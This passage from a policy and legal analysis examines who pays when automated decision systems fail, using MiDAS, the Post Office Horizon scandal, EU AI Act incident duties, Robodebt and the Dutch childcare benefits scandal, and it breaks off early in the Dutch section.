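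The MiDAS litigation is the best test of the theory so far. In 2018, a federal judge allowed constitutional claims to proceed against SAS and CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, finding that they could plausibly be state actors. FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, did not dispute that it was one. The judge dismissed the Michigan-law claims against the companies for negligence, defective products and conspiracy, so the claimants' remaining case against the suppliers depended on the state-actor argument.

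Later evidence fits the theory less well. Crawford and Schultz described the state in the disability cases as little more than a shell for its suppliers' conduct. But agency witnesses told the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan that the agency alone controlled the rules for finding fraud and that no supplier's employees had written the wording of the notices. FAST had configured almost all of the system, but to the agency's specifications.

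CSG urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, and proposed averaging a claimant's earnings over time when better information was missing. But it also recommended that an examiner review the system's findings, which the agency did not require. The judge considered CSG's connection to the harm a closer question than FAST's, because advice alone would not have been enough to establish it, but noted that CSG had also managed the project.

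FAST argued that the state had told it what to do. The judge replied that "just following orders" had not been a respected defence since the Second World War, and let the case continue without ruling on whether FAST was liable. In 2021 the court refused to let the claimants represent a wider class. Four of them eventually settled with FAST and CSG for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Both suppliers said they would have won at trial.

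The settlement averaged $45,000 per person before legal fees, far more than members of the class action against the state received. But thousands of other victims got nothing from the suppliers, and the settlement was a small deterrent. Bridge Detroit's *He took down Michigan's unemployment system. Now, he's struggling to fix it* reports that Michigan paid FAST more than $51 million between 2011 and mid-2020. Even if FAST paid the whole settlement, it cost the company about 0.35% of that amount.

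If more courts accept the argument, suppliers could have less protection than the officials they work for. In *Richardson v. McKnight*, the Supreme Court denied qualified immunity to guards at a private prison, and a software company might not get it either. That would give victims someone to sue when officials are immune. But suppliers would probably raise their prices to cover the risk, so taxpayers might end up paying. The Supreme Court made a similar assumption about military suppliers when it created the government contractor defence, which shields some of them from injury claims.

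Crawford and Schultz accept that the case for their approach weakens if other laws allow victims to sue suppliers. Their approach is most persuasive for systems like Houston's, where the supplier controlled the reasoning and kept it secret. Private-sector claimants are trying a comparable argument against Workday. They say its screening software made the company an agent of the employers that used the software.

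### The Post Office and Fujitsu

Horizon, the faulty accounting software that led to the prosecution of British sub-postmasters, was not AI either, but its case shows how state ownership can affect compensation. The Post Office is a state-owned company, so sub-postmasters could sue it for breach of contract without having to overcome sovereign immunity. In December 2019, it settled with 555 of them for £57.75 million. Legal and funding costs left them about £12 million, or roughly £22,000 each. Days later, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times.

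The Post Office could not afford to compensate everyone, so the government, which owns it, funded a series of schemes. After a television drama about the scandal caused a public outcry in January 2024, Parliament passed a law that May quashing hundreds of convictions at once. People whose convictions it overturned could accept a fixed £600,000 or ask for an individual assessment. By October 2025, the schemes had paid more than £1.2 billion to over 9,000 people, about 20 times the value of the 2019 settlement.

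Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, had contributed nothing to those schemes by the end of 2025. Its European head, Paul Patterson, told MPs in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute, but Fujitsu wanted to wait for the public inquiry's findings before agreeing on a sum. Sub-postmasters had contracts with the Post Office, not Fujitsu, which made Fujitsu harder to sue. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster whom the Post Office had bankrupted after a civil trial, sued both companies in 2025.

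A private company with the Post Office's finances would probably have become insolvent before paying £1.2 billion, so in that respect the victims were better off because the state owned the company that had accused them. But most of the money depended on decisions by ministers and Parliament rather than on damages won in court. Ministers and Parliament acted most decisively after the scandal had become famous, and victims of a less publicised failure could not count on the same treatment.

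### When the state only provides finance

State investment in a supplier has much less effect on claims for damages. A wrongly blocked customer has the same claim against a bank that uses Quantexa's software whether or not British Patient Capital owns shares in Quantexa. Limited liability protects the state like any other shareholder, so investing does not by itself make it liable. The investment also does not give Quantexa the state's immunity.

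Receiving public money does not usually give a private organization constitutional duties. The US Supreme Court held in *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982) that a private school for children with special needs was not a state actor when it dismissed staff, although the state funded it. Crawford and Schultz attribute the result to the absence of state coercion or influence over the dismissals. Under that reasoning, an AI company with a government grant would have no constitutional duties to the people its customers serve unless the state coerced or influenced the decision that harmed them.

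The government was also just a shareholder in the Post Office, but it owned all the shares, and voters held ministers responsible for what the company had done. Few people would blame a minister for a bank's error just because a public fund holds a small stake in the bank's software supplier. Victims of such an error would therefore have no legal claim on public money and could expect little political pressure for the state to compensate them.

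## What the EU AI Act requires of public and private users after a failure

The EU AI Act mostly applies the same rules to public bodies, their contractors and ordinary companies, although a damages claim can succeed or fail depending on which of these the defendant is. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that, in the amended text, the definitions of supplier and user organisation both include any "public authority, agency or other body". A benefits agency and a bank therefore start with the same duties, and most differences between them come from specific exceptions.

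Most duties after a failure apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, policing, decisions on public benefits and, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes, assessing creditworthiness. A public authority's fraud model could easily be high-risk, because the list covers systems that help public authorities decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim a benefit. But the entry on credit scoring makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so these duties usually don't apply to a bank's fraud software. They probably wouldn't apply to simple rule-based systems like MiDAS in either sector.

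### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law postponed the rules for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

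The articles on registration and incident reporting formally took effect as scheduled in August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the article that defines which systems are high-risk. Suppliers of stand-alone systems therefore probably have nothing to report until December 2027, and there is no record yet of regulators applying these duties to a public body.

### From suspension to recall

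The user organisation acts first. Under *Article 26* of the Act, it must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that even correct use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the supplier and the national regulator (the "market surveillance authority"). After a serious incident, it must inform the supplier immediately and then the regulator. A suspension, like a cancellation, does not bind the supplier's other customers.

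Banks meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. The text of this concession mentions only monitoring, though a bank might argue that it also covers the duties to suspend and notify because they are in the same paragraph. Police forces do not have to pass on sensitive operational data.

A serious incident is a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

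- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights

Wrong decisions about loans or benefits will usually have to fit the last of these, and those that discriminate by sex or ethnic origin often will. A model that refuses eligible people more or less at random is harder to classify, though a lawyer could argue that the organisation broke data protection law by using inaccurate information about them. In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance with practical examples, announced in *AI Act* (2025).

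The supplier then has to report the incident to the regulator. Article 73 requires it to do so as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and within 15 days at most. The limit is 10 days if someone died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach that harms people in several member states. Suppliers to international banks are more likely to face the two-day limit than suppliers to a national benefits agency. The time can start running when the user organisation becomes aware of the incident, so an agency that waits a week before calling its supplier uses up about half of the 15 days. To meet the deadline, a supplier may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

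These reports go to regulators, not to the public. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the regulator must also inform the public bodies that enforce those rights, such as equality authorities.

Article 73's 15-day reporting limit may not cover systems that an organisation builds for its own use. The article applies to suppliers of systems "placed on the Union market", a phrase the Act uses for supply in the course of a commercial activity. A literal reading excludes an agency or bank that wrote its own software. Each would still have to inform the regulator immediately as a user organisation. But no outside supplier would have its own duty to report, so if the organisation did not report the failure, the regulator might never find out.

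Correcting the fault is mainly the supplier's job. If a supplier has reason to think its system breaks the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct the system, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it, and to inform the organisations using it. The supplier must also investigate a serious incident, and must tell the regulator before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

The regulator has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. If it finds that a system is dangerous and breaks the Act, it can order a correction, withdrawal or recall under Article 79, within 15 working days at most. If nobody complies, it can ban the system from the national market. Under Article 82, it can also demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. These powers also cover systems in public use, where the regulator may have to order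 another part of the same state to stop using software on which benefit payments depend.

None of these steps reverses a decision or compensates anyone. User organisations have to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and people can ask for an explanation of a particular decision. But the Act does not require anyone to tell them afterwards that the system was faulty. The Act encourages organisations to put things right only indirectly, by requiring regulators to consider what an organisation did to reduce the harm when they set a fine. An agency or bank that promptly corrected its wrong decisions might therefore pay less.

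### General-purpose AI

Under Article 25, an agency that adapts a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, to assess benefit claims becomes the supplier of a high-risk system and takes on all of a supplier's duties. The same applies to a bank that adapts one for credit scoring. The original developer must help them, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be converted to high-risk uses.

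If a company sells a benefits system built on its own general-purpose model, it usually answers to the Commission's AI Office, not to a national regulator. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can order a recall and fine the company, and it must publish its decisions and name the companies involved. The agency that bought the system still answers to its national regulator. A single failure could therefore lead to two investigations, but the Act guarantees publication only of the AI Office's decision about the company.

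### Stricter rules for public bodies

Suppliers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database, whoever their customers are. Under Article 49 of the Act, public authorities and those acting on their behalf must also register their use of these systems, and may not use one that the supplier has not registered. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database confirms that other users do not have to register.

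After a failure, the supplier's database entry has to state whether the system is still in service or has been recalled, but not what went wrong. A benefit claimant who sees that a system has been recalled can check whether the agency used it, but a bank customer cannot check whether the bank did, because only the supplier appears in the database. The claimant's check depends on the agency keeping its entry accurate, as with the national algorithm registers that some countries already run.

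Public bodies must also assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must state which groups are at risk, what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, and how people can complain. In a later dispute, it would be useful evidence of whether the organisation had foreseen the problem. The organisation sends the results to the regulator, and a public body's database entry includes a summary.

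The duty to carry out an assessment also applies to private companies that provide public services, or that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A bank with a credit-scoring system therefore has the same duty as a benefits agency. The sectors differ more in hiring, where a ministry that uses software to rank job applicants needs an assessment but a retailer using the same software does not.

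The EU AI Act is stricter on older systems intended for public authorities than on those used by companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules cover systems that were on the market before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For companies, this exemption has no end date, so a bank could use an unchanged scoring model for decades without coming under these rules. The Omnibus even lets suppliers sell new copies of an old system under the exemption, as long as the design stays the same. Under the Act's *Article 111*, however, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. (The Commission's general FAQ page gives 31 December 2030, but the date in the Act prevails.)

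State ownership or funding matters less. A state-owned company that competes commercially may not count as a public authority, and would then not have to register its use of a system. The Act has no special rule for a supplier with a public investor, so British Patient Capital's stake in Quantexa would not change anyone's duties in the EU.

### Fines on public authorities

Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum fines. For most breaches of their duties, suppliers and user organisations can be fined up to €15 million or, if they are companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for banned practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, is €35 million or 7%. For small companies, the lower figure applies in each case.

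A public authority has no turnover in this sense, so its maximum fine is lower than a large company's. Under Article 99(8), each member state decides how far regulators may fine its public bodies. A country could allow the full €15 million, set a lower maximum or rule out fines.

National implementation has been slow. Member states were supposed to have penalty rules and regulators in place by 2 August 2025. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points still had only eight of 27 entries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026), an April survey of 19 countries, had to cover proposed laws as well as adopted ones.

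The General Data Protection Regulation left countries the same choice about fining public bodies, and their decisions suggest how widely they may differ on AI. Germany generally exempts its public bodies from data protection fines. Ireland caps the fines at €1 million unless the body competes with private firms, and Sweden caps them at 10 million kronor, a little under €1 million. The Netherlands allows fines up to the regulation's own maximum. These countries can choose differently for AI, but a legislature drafting an AI law has an obvious model in its own data protection rules.

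The EU set low maximum fines for its own institutions. Article 100 caps them at €750,000 for most breaches, a twentieth of the €15 million in Article 99.

Exempting public bodies from fines may not weaken deterrence much. A fine on a benefits agency usually goes back to the treasury that funds the agency. Levinson thought officials cared little about damages, and they may care as little about fines, especially if the treasury makes up the loss.

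Under Article 99, a user organisation that does not tell its supplier about a serious incident risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Oddly, the article's list of duties omits the supplier's own duty to report the incident to the regulator, so the penalty for not reporting depends on national law. The AI Office, by contrast, can fine the suppliers it supervises for any breach.

### Police, migration and military systems

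When police or migration and border authorities use a high-risk system listed for their fields, the registration goes into a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. That section omits the summary of the fundamental-rights assessment. If a supplier recalled a system for assessing asylum claims, an applicant harmed by the system could not learn of the recall from the database. The police must, however, report to regulators every year on their use of AI to identify people from recorded footage.

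The Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, not on who runs the system, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. But because states are the main buyers of such systems, most of the deployments it exempts are state-funded. Since the exemption requires an exclusive purpose, the Act would apply to a police force's use of a military image-recognition system to look for burglars.

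### The same fault at a bank and a benefits agency

Suppose a bank and a national unemployment agency each buy a new scoring system in January 2028, from different suppliers. Both systems treat months on maternity leave as months without income, so the bank refuses loans to women who qualify for them, and the agency refuses women unemployment benefit. Staff at both organisations notice the pattern on 1 March. EU equality law covers both credit and unemployment benefit, so both faults probably count as serious incidents.

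| | Bank | Unemployment agency |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the system | Yes | Yes |
| Inform the supplier, then the regulator | Immediately; the regulator is normally the financial supervisor | Immediately; the regulator is the one its country has chosen |
| Supplier's report to the regulator | By 16 March | By 16 March |
| Regulator's first measures | Within seven days of the report | Within seven days of the report |
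| Inform the women refused | No duty under the Act | No duty under the Act |
| Public record of who used the system | None | The agency's database entry |
| Maximum fine on the user organisation | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million, a lower cap or nothing, depending on the country |
| Maximum fine on the supplier for not correcting the system | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for a large company | The same |

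If the bank also used the system in several other member states, its supplier might have only until 3 March to report.

The fines are for breaching the Act's duties, not for the fault itself. If both organisations had monitored their systems properly and reported the problem at once, neither would necessarily be fined. If both had known about the problem for six months without reporting it, a bank with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while the agency could be fined €15 million at most. In a country that exempts public bodies from fines, the regulator could still order the agency to stop using the system.

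The regulator could still fine the agency's supplier if the supplier had broken its own duties. But if the agency had built the system itself, it would be both supplier and user organisation, and the regulator in that country could not fine anyone.

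## Robodebt in Australia

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for and reclaim overpaid welfare benefits. It unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The government collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, an average of roughly A$2,000 each.

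The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, developed and ran the scheme itself, and the class action over it was against the federal government alone. The scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year and did not use machine learning. Anyone who knew about this averaging could have predicted many of the errors. Even so, the government took more than four years to stop the scheme, and some victims will not receive their compensation until 2028.

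### Income averaging

Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, and recipients reported them every fortnight. The tax office held annual figures. Robodebt divided a person's annual figure by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with each of their reports.

Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, a total of $13,000. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. Averaging spreads her $13,000 across all 26 fortnights at $500 each, so she appears to have hidden $500 each time she reported zero. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100, which is simpler than the real rules, the department would calculate an overpayment of $200 a fortnight and demand $2,600 that she does not owe.

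Averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings stay the same all year, and many benefit recipients do not work standard hours. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher, pointed out in The Conversation that the method was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

The department first asked people to explain the discrepancy. Someone with old payslips might manage this, but the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year. If a person did not reply or could not prove their earnings, the department treated the average as their actual income, then took the resulting debt from their future benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

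According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), compliance officers had long used averaging as a last resort, usually after trying to get better evidence from the recipient and from third parties. Robodebt dropped the search for better evidence and applied the average to everyone who failed to respond. This saved a lot of labour, but it left recipients to disprove debts that nobody had investigated.

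### Five years of warnings

The first warning came before the scheme started. In late 2014, Human Services described its idea to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. Lawyers there advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required the department to consider what people had actually earned each fortnight. Policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong.

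In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, received a briefing that said the plan would need a change in the law. He agreed that the two departments should develop the plan and work on the necessary legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March said no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

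By the end of 2016, the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism. Human Services paused it in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, began an inquiry. In March, Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, decided that using averaging to raise debts was unlawful, as The Canberra Times reported. Other tribunal members reached the same conclusion in many cases.

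These rulings did not stop the scheme because each one decided a single person's debt, so the department could accept the result and keep using averaging in all other cases. The New Daily (2023) reported that a later inquiry questioned an official about the department's choice not to appeal any of the tribunal's decisions. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which, unlike the first, published its social security decisions. By not appealing, the department avoided a public ruling that other recipients could have cited.

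The Ombudsman's inquiry helped the scheme survive. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that Robodebt was operating consistently with the law, and averaging resumed that August. Officials at Social Services had misled the Ombudsman about their department's legal advice. The Ombudsman was a forum in Bovens's sense and had no stake in the scheme, but it depended on the departments for the facts. Ministers could answer their critics with the mistaken conclusion for two more years.

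In 2019, two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The government cancelled the first woman's debt before the court ruled. In September, while the second case was pending, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with the law. In November, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income, and it conceded the second case.

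The order of events suggests that litigation did more than publicity to end Robodebt. Press coverage and a Senate inquiry in 2017 embarrassed the government but did not stop the scheme. The test cases mattered because the government had to defend averaging in court, where it could not limit the ruling to one person. They did not work by bringing hidden facts to light, as Gilles thought lawsuits did, because tribunal members had already understood the fault for more than two years.

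### Refunds and the first settlement

The government reversed the debts fairly quickly once the scheme had ended. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme notes that in 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The government also undertook to refund what it had collected. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* describes the 2020 deal as a $1.8 billion settlement, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. These returned people to roughly where they would have been without the scheme, but did not compensate them for the years in between.

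The class action, which started in November 2019, sought more than refunds. It claimed that the government had been negligent and had unjustly enriched itself by keeping money it had no right to. In June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement of about $112 million, less than $300 for each of the 381,000 people who had repaid money. People who had received unlawful demands but paid nothing got no share.

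The claimants had also alleged that the government knew it was acting unlawfully, which could have led to much higher damages. Murphy found little evidence for this and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. He wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that this was different from proving they actually knew the scheme was unlawful.

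### The Royal Commission

A royal commission is a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify and organisations to hand over documents. The Labor Party had promised one on Robodebt and set it up in August 2022, three months after winning a general election. The inquiry had a budget of about $30 million, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). It received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, as Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) records.

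The July 2023 report by the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, traced the 2014 legal advice through both departments and showed how the warning about legislation had disappeared from the proposal to Cabinet. She concluded that the scheme's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty had been apparent by the start of 2017. She also found that Alan Tudge had abused his power as minister for human services by using benefit recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

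The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) published many thousands of documents. The lawyers in the class action had never seen many of them, even though parties to a lawsuit normally have to disclose relevant documents to each other. Freedom-of-information requests would not have produced them either, because the law exempts Cabinet documents. The commission recommended repealing this exemption. The government accepted its other recommendations at least in principle, but not this one, so exposing a similar failure in Cabinet might well take another royal commission.

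Some of the recommendations concerned automation in general, including publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and considering a body to audit such systems. Publishing Robodebt's rules in 2015 would have exposed its main fault immediately. The code of a machine-learning model would be less useful to experts unless they could also test the model on real cases.

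If the previous government had won the 2022 election, it probably would not have ordered such an inquiry into its own scheme, and the documents might have stayed secret. The inquiry is therefore evidence that elections can produce accountability. The election did this mainly by replacing the people who had run Robodebt with rivals who had good reason to investigate it, rather than by making the government fear losing votes over a faulty system.

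### Misfeasance in public office

The documents made a new legal claim possible. Misfeasance in public office is one of the few civil wrongs that only public officials can commit. As Beach sets out, a claimant must prove four things:

- an official did something that was beyond their legal powers
- the official did it while purporting to carry out public duties
- the official knew that it was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and also intended harm, knew that harm was likely or consciously disregarded the risk
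- the act harmed the claimant

The government had already admitted that debts based on averaging alone had no proper legal basis, so the difficulty for Robodebt's victims was proving the third requirement of misfeasance. Even serious carelessness does not meet it, so an official who honestly but foolishly believed that averaging was lawful has not committed misfeasance. Claimants usually need internal papers to show what the official knew, and the class action did not have them in 2021.

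In September 2024, two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They argued that Murphy could not have found $112 million reasonable if he had seen the new evidence. They wanted to reopen the case and claim misfeasance by five senior officials. The government agreed to a new settlement in July 2025, a month before the appeal was due to start.

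Because of that agreement, no court has decided whether any of the five committed misfeasance. Beach thought the main dispute at a trial would have been what each official knew, and that the case was stronger for 2017 onwards than for 2015. He expected "smooth sailing" in holding the government liable for its employees if the claimants proved misfeasance.

A misfeasance claim does not require a duty of care, but it does require proof of what officials knew, so the victims' compensation depended on disclosure. A customer suing a bank for breach of contract would not usually need such proof. Robodebt's victims got their refunds without it, but substantial compensation for the harm came only after a $30 million inquiry had published the government's files.

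### The second settlement

Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million. Of this, $475 million is for compensation, up to $60 million for running the payment scheme and $13.5 million for legal costs. When the government announced the deal, it said this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

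Most people can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment of their losses. The fixed payments depend on what happened to their debt.

| Situation | Fixed payment |
|---|---|
| Debt based entirely on averaging, and the government collected some or all of it | $1,750, without proof of loss |
| Debt later recalculated without averaging, and the government had collected more than the new amount | $1,750, without proof of loss |
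| Debt based at least partly on averaging, but the government collected nothing | $1,000, with proof that the debt caused loss |
| Debt later recalculated without averaging, and the government had collected no more than the new amount | $1,000, with proof that the debt caused loss |
| Received a Robodebt notice, but the debt came from income information the person then supplied | Nothing |
| Developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, to which a Robodebt had materially contributed | Individual assessment only |

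An individual assessment can lead to a much larger payment but requires evidence. Someone who developed a recognised psychiatric illness can receive up to $50,000 for it. Compensation for distress and similar harm resulting from a financial loss or physical injury is capped at $20,000. Compensation for further financial losses is not capped, nor are aggravated damages, which compensate for especially offensive conduct. If the assessed claims exceed the money available, everyone who chose individual assessment will receive proportionately less, though the lawyers expect to pay close to the full amounts.

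Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, expects fixed payments to be made between October 2026 and March 2027 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). Individual payments should start in mid-2028, and the court heard that they would end by July 2028. A person who received an unlawful demand in 2016 could therefore wait 12 years for full compensation.

About 125,000 people will share the money, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. They will receive an average of about $3,500 each after deductions if the scheme spends the whole fund. Only about a third of those eligible had registered by March 2026, similar to the 39% who claimed in the Michigan settlement over MiDAS. The first Robodebt settlement had not required registration. Beach suggested that many of those affected may struggle with any bureaucracy, though he did not treat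 the low registration rate as a sign of dissatisfaction.

The registration requirement also kept the settlement affordable. If all 381,000 people who had repaid money had qualified for $1,750 and claimed it, the fixed payments alone would have cost about $667 million, far more than the fund contains. Any money left over goes back to the government.

The victims also relied on Omni Bridgeway, a company that finances lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. It paid for much of the work on the appeal and asked for $71.25 million. Beach allowed $35 million, about six times what the company had spent, because he considered the larger sum out of proportion to its investment and risk. But he accepted that without Omni Bridgeway the victims might have received nothing beyond the first settlement. An investor might not have funded a lawsuit over a smaller scheme with the same fault.

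The settlement came very late for a deterrent. The officials and ministers who approved Robodebt in 2015 could claim its expected savings in that year's budget, but a different government had to pay most of the compensation more than a decade later. That weakens the deterrent even if politicians resent paying damages as much as Rosenthal thinks.

### Consequences for ministers and officials

The Royal Commission put its recommendations about individuals in a sealed chapter and sent them to several bodies, including the federal police, the public service commissioner and the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The chapter became public in March 2026, after all the resulting investigations had finished, according to Canberra Daily.

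The public service commissioner investigated 16 officials and in September 2024 found that 12 had broken the service's code of conduct. He named only two, both former heads of Human Services. The New Daily (2024) reported 12 breaches by Kathryn Campbell, including failing to seek legal advice and to inform the minister, and 13 by her successor, Renée Leon. Both had already left the public service, so the commissioner could not demote or dismiss them. The Royal Commission had recommended changing the law to allow formal disciplinary findings against former officials.

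In April 2024, the National Anti-Corruption Commission decided not to investigate the six people referred to it. It said that the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct and that it had no power to impose sanctions (Curtis, *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*). After complaints, the anti-corruption commission's inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A former High Court judge reconsidered the decision, and an investigation began in April 2025.

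The commission published its findings on 11 March 2026. It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

- Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told Social Services officials in 2015 that the revised proposal would not involve averaging, although he knew that it would. He also deleted the reference to averaging from the Cabinet proposal.
- Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

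The commission cleared Morrison, Campbell and two other officials, Annette Musolino and Catherine Halbert, of corruption. Withnell and Wilson had retired, and the commission did not refer either to prosecutors. It had reached its findings on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. It could make witnesses answer its questions, but prosecutors cannot use the key admissions in court. Compelling testimony therefore brought out the facts but made punishment harder. Admati and colleagues describe a similar conflict for companies that report themselves.

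The two commissions disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He had read in February 2015 that the plan needed new legislation, but a few weeks later he put forward a proposal stating that it needed none, without asking why this had changed. The Commission also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice.

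The National Anti-Corruption Commission considered Morrison's behaviour unsurprising because departments often changed their views while developing a proposal, and ministers relied on the final version that department heads had approved. The Robodebt proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission. The commission also heard that compliance officers had used averaging in the past, but it did not decide whether anyone had told Morrison this. Morrison (2026) said in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the findings cleared him of misleading Cabinet.

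Part of the disagreement comes from the commissions' different tasks. The Royal Commission judged whether Morrison had met his responsibilities as a minister, while the anti-corruption commission later looked for personal dishonesty. A minister can fail to meet those responsibilities without being dishonest. But the anti-corruption commission also said that Morrison could not have been expected to notice the problem. If that is right, a minister can be responsible for a system affecting hundreds of thousands of people without having to ask why a known legal obstacle has disappeared. Its evidence is also harder to assess than the Royal Commission's because its hearings were private.

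The commission agreed that Robodebt involved serious maladministration but stressed that maladministration is not the same as corruption. The Greens, a smaller opposition party, complained that the scheme's "architects" had "walked away scot-free", according to The Point (2026). That complaint understates the damage to some reputations, but the known penalties were light for a scheme on this scale, and the most senior people suffered mainly from bad publicity.

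### Robodebt and private debt collection

A private lender could have made the same mistake with the same software, but it would have had more trouble collecting the money. If a borrower disputed the debt, the lender would usually have had to sue and prove it before taking anything from their income. Human Services could reduce the person's next benefit payment or take their tax refund without suing.

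The government also had more time than other creditors to recover debts, because Parliament had removed a six-year limit on recovering social security debts in 2016. The Royal Commission recommended restoring the limit because it saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors. It also recommended that Services Australia follow the guidelines Australian regulators issue to private debt collectors.

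The same control over the debts made them easier to reverse. Once the government gave in, it could cancel every affected debt at once, without waiting for each person to complain. It could also afford to return $751 million and later promise hundreds of millions more in compensation, payments that might have bankrupted a lender. But a lender that lost a test case in its first year might have stopped much earlier.

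We cannot tell from Robodebt which would have happened, because no Australian company ran a comparable scheme over the same period. The case disproves the claim that states always escape paying for automated failures, and it shows that a public body can ignore repeated rulings against it for years. It does not show how often either happens. Robodebt is well documented because it became a national scandal and a new government chose to investigate it, and neither is likely for a faulty system that harms a few hundred people.

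Royal commissions can also investigate private companies. One examined misconduct by Australia's banks from 2017 to 2019. Both the banks' victims and Robodebt's needed a government to decide that their treatment deserved an inquiry. But the government investigating Robodebt also controlled the files and had to pay the compensation, which gives most governments a reason not to hold an inquiry.

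## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*. Marriages broke up, families lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. Unlike Robodebt and MiDAS, the scandal involved machine learning. From 2013, the tax office used a self-learning model to help choose which applications staff would check. The model could do serious harm only because the law was so harsh and officials were so quick to suspect fraud, though its use is why people often call the case an AI scandal.

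In December 2020 the government also took the unusual step of promising at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, without requiring anyone to sue.

### A harsh law, suspicious officials and a risk model

The Netherlands pays childcare benefit in advance, and parents cover the rest of the bill. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her whole share, the tax office decided she was entitled to nothing and reclaimed the full year's benefit.

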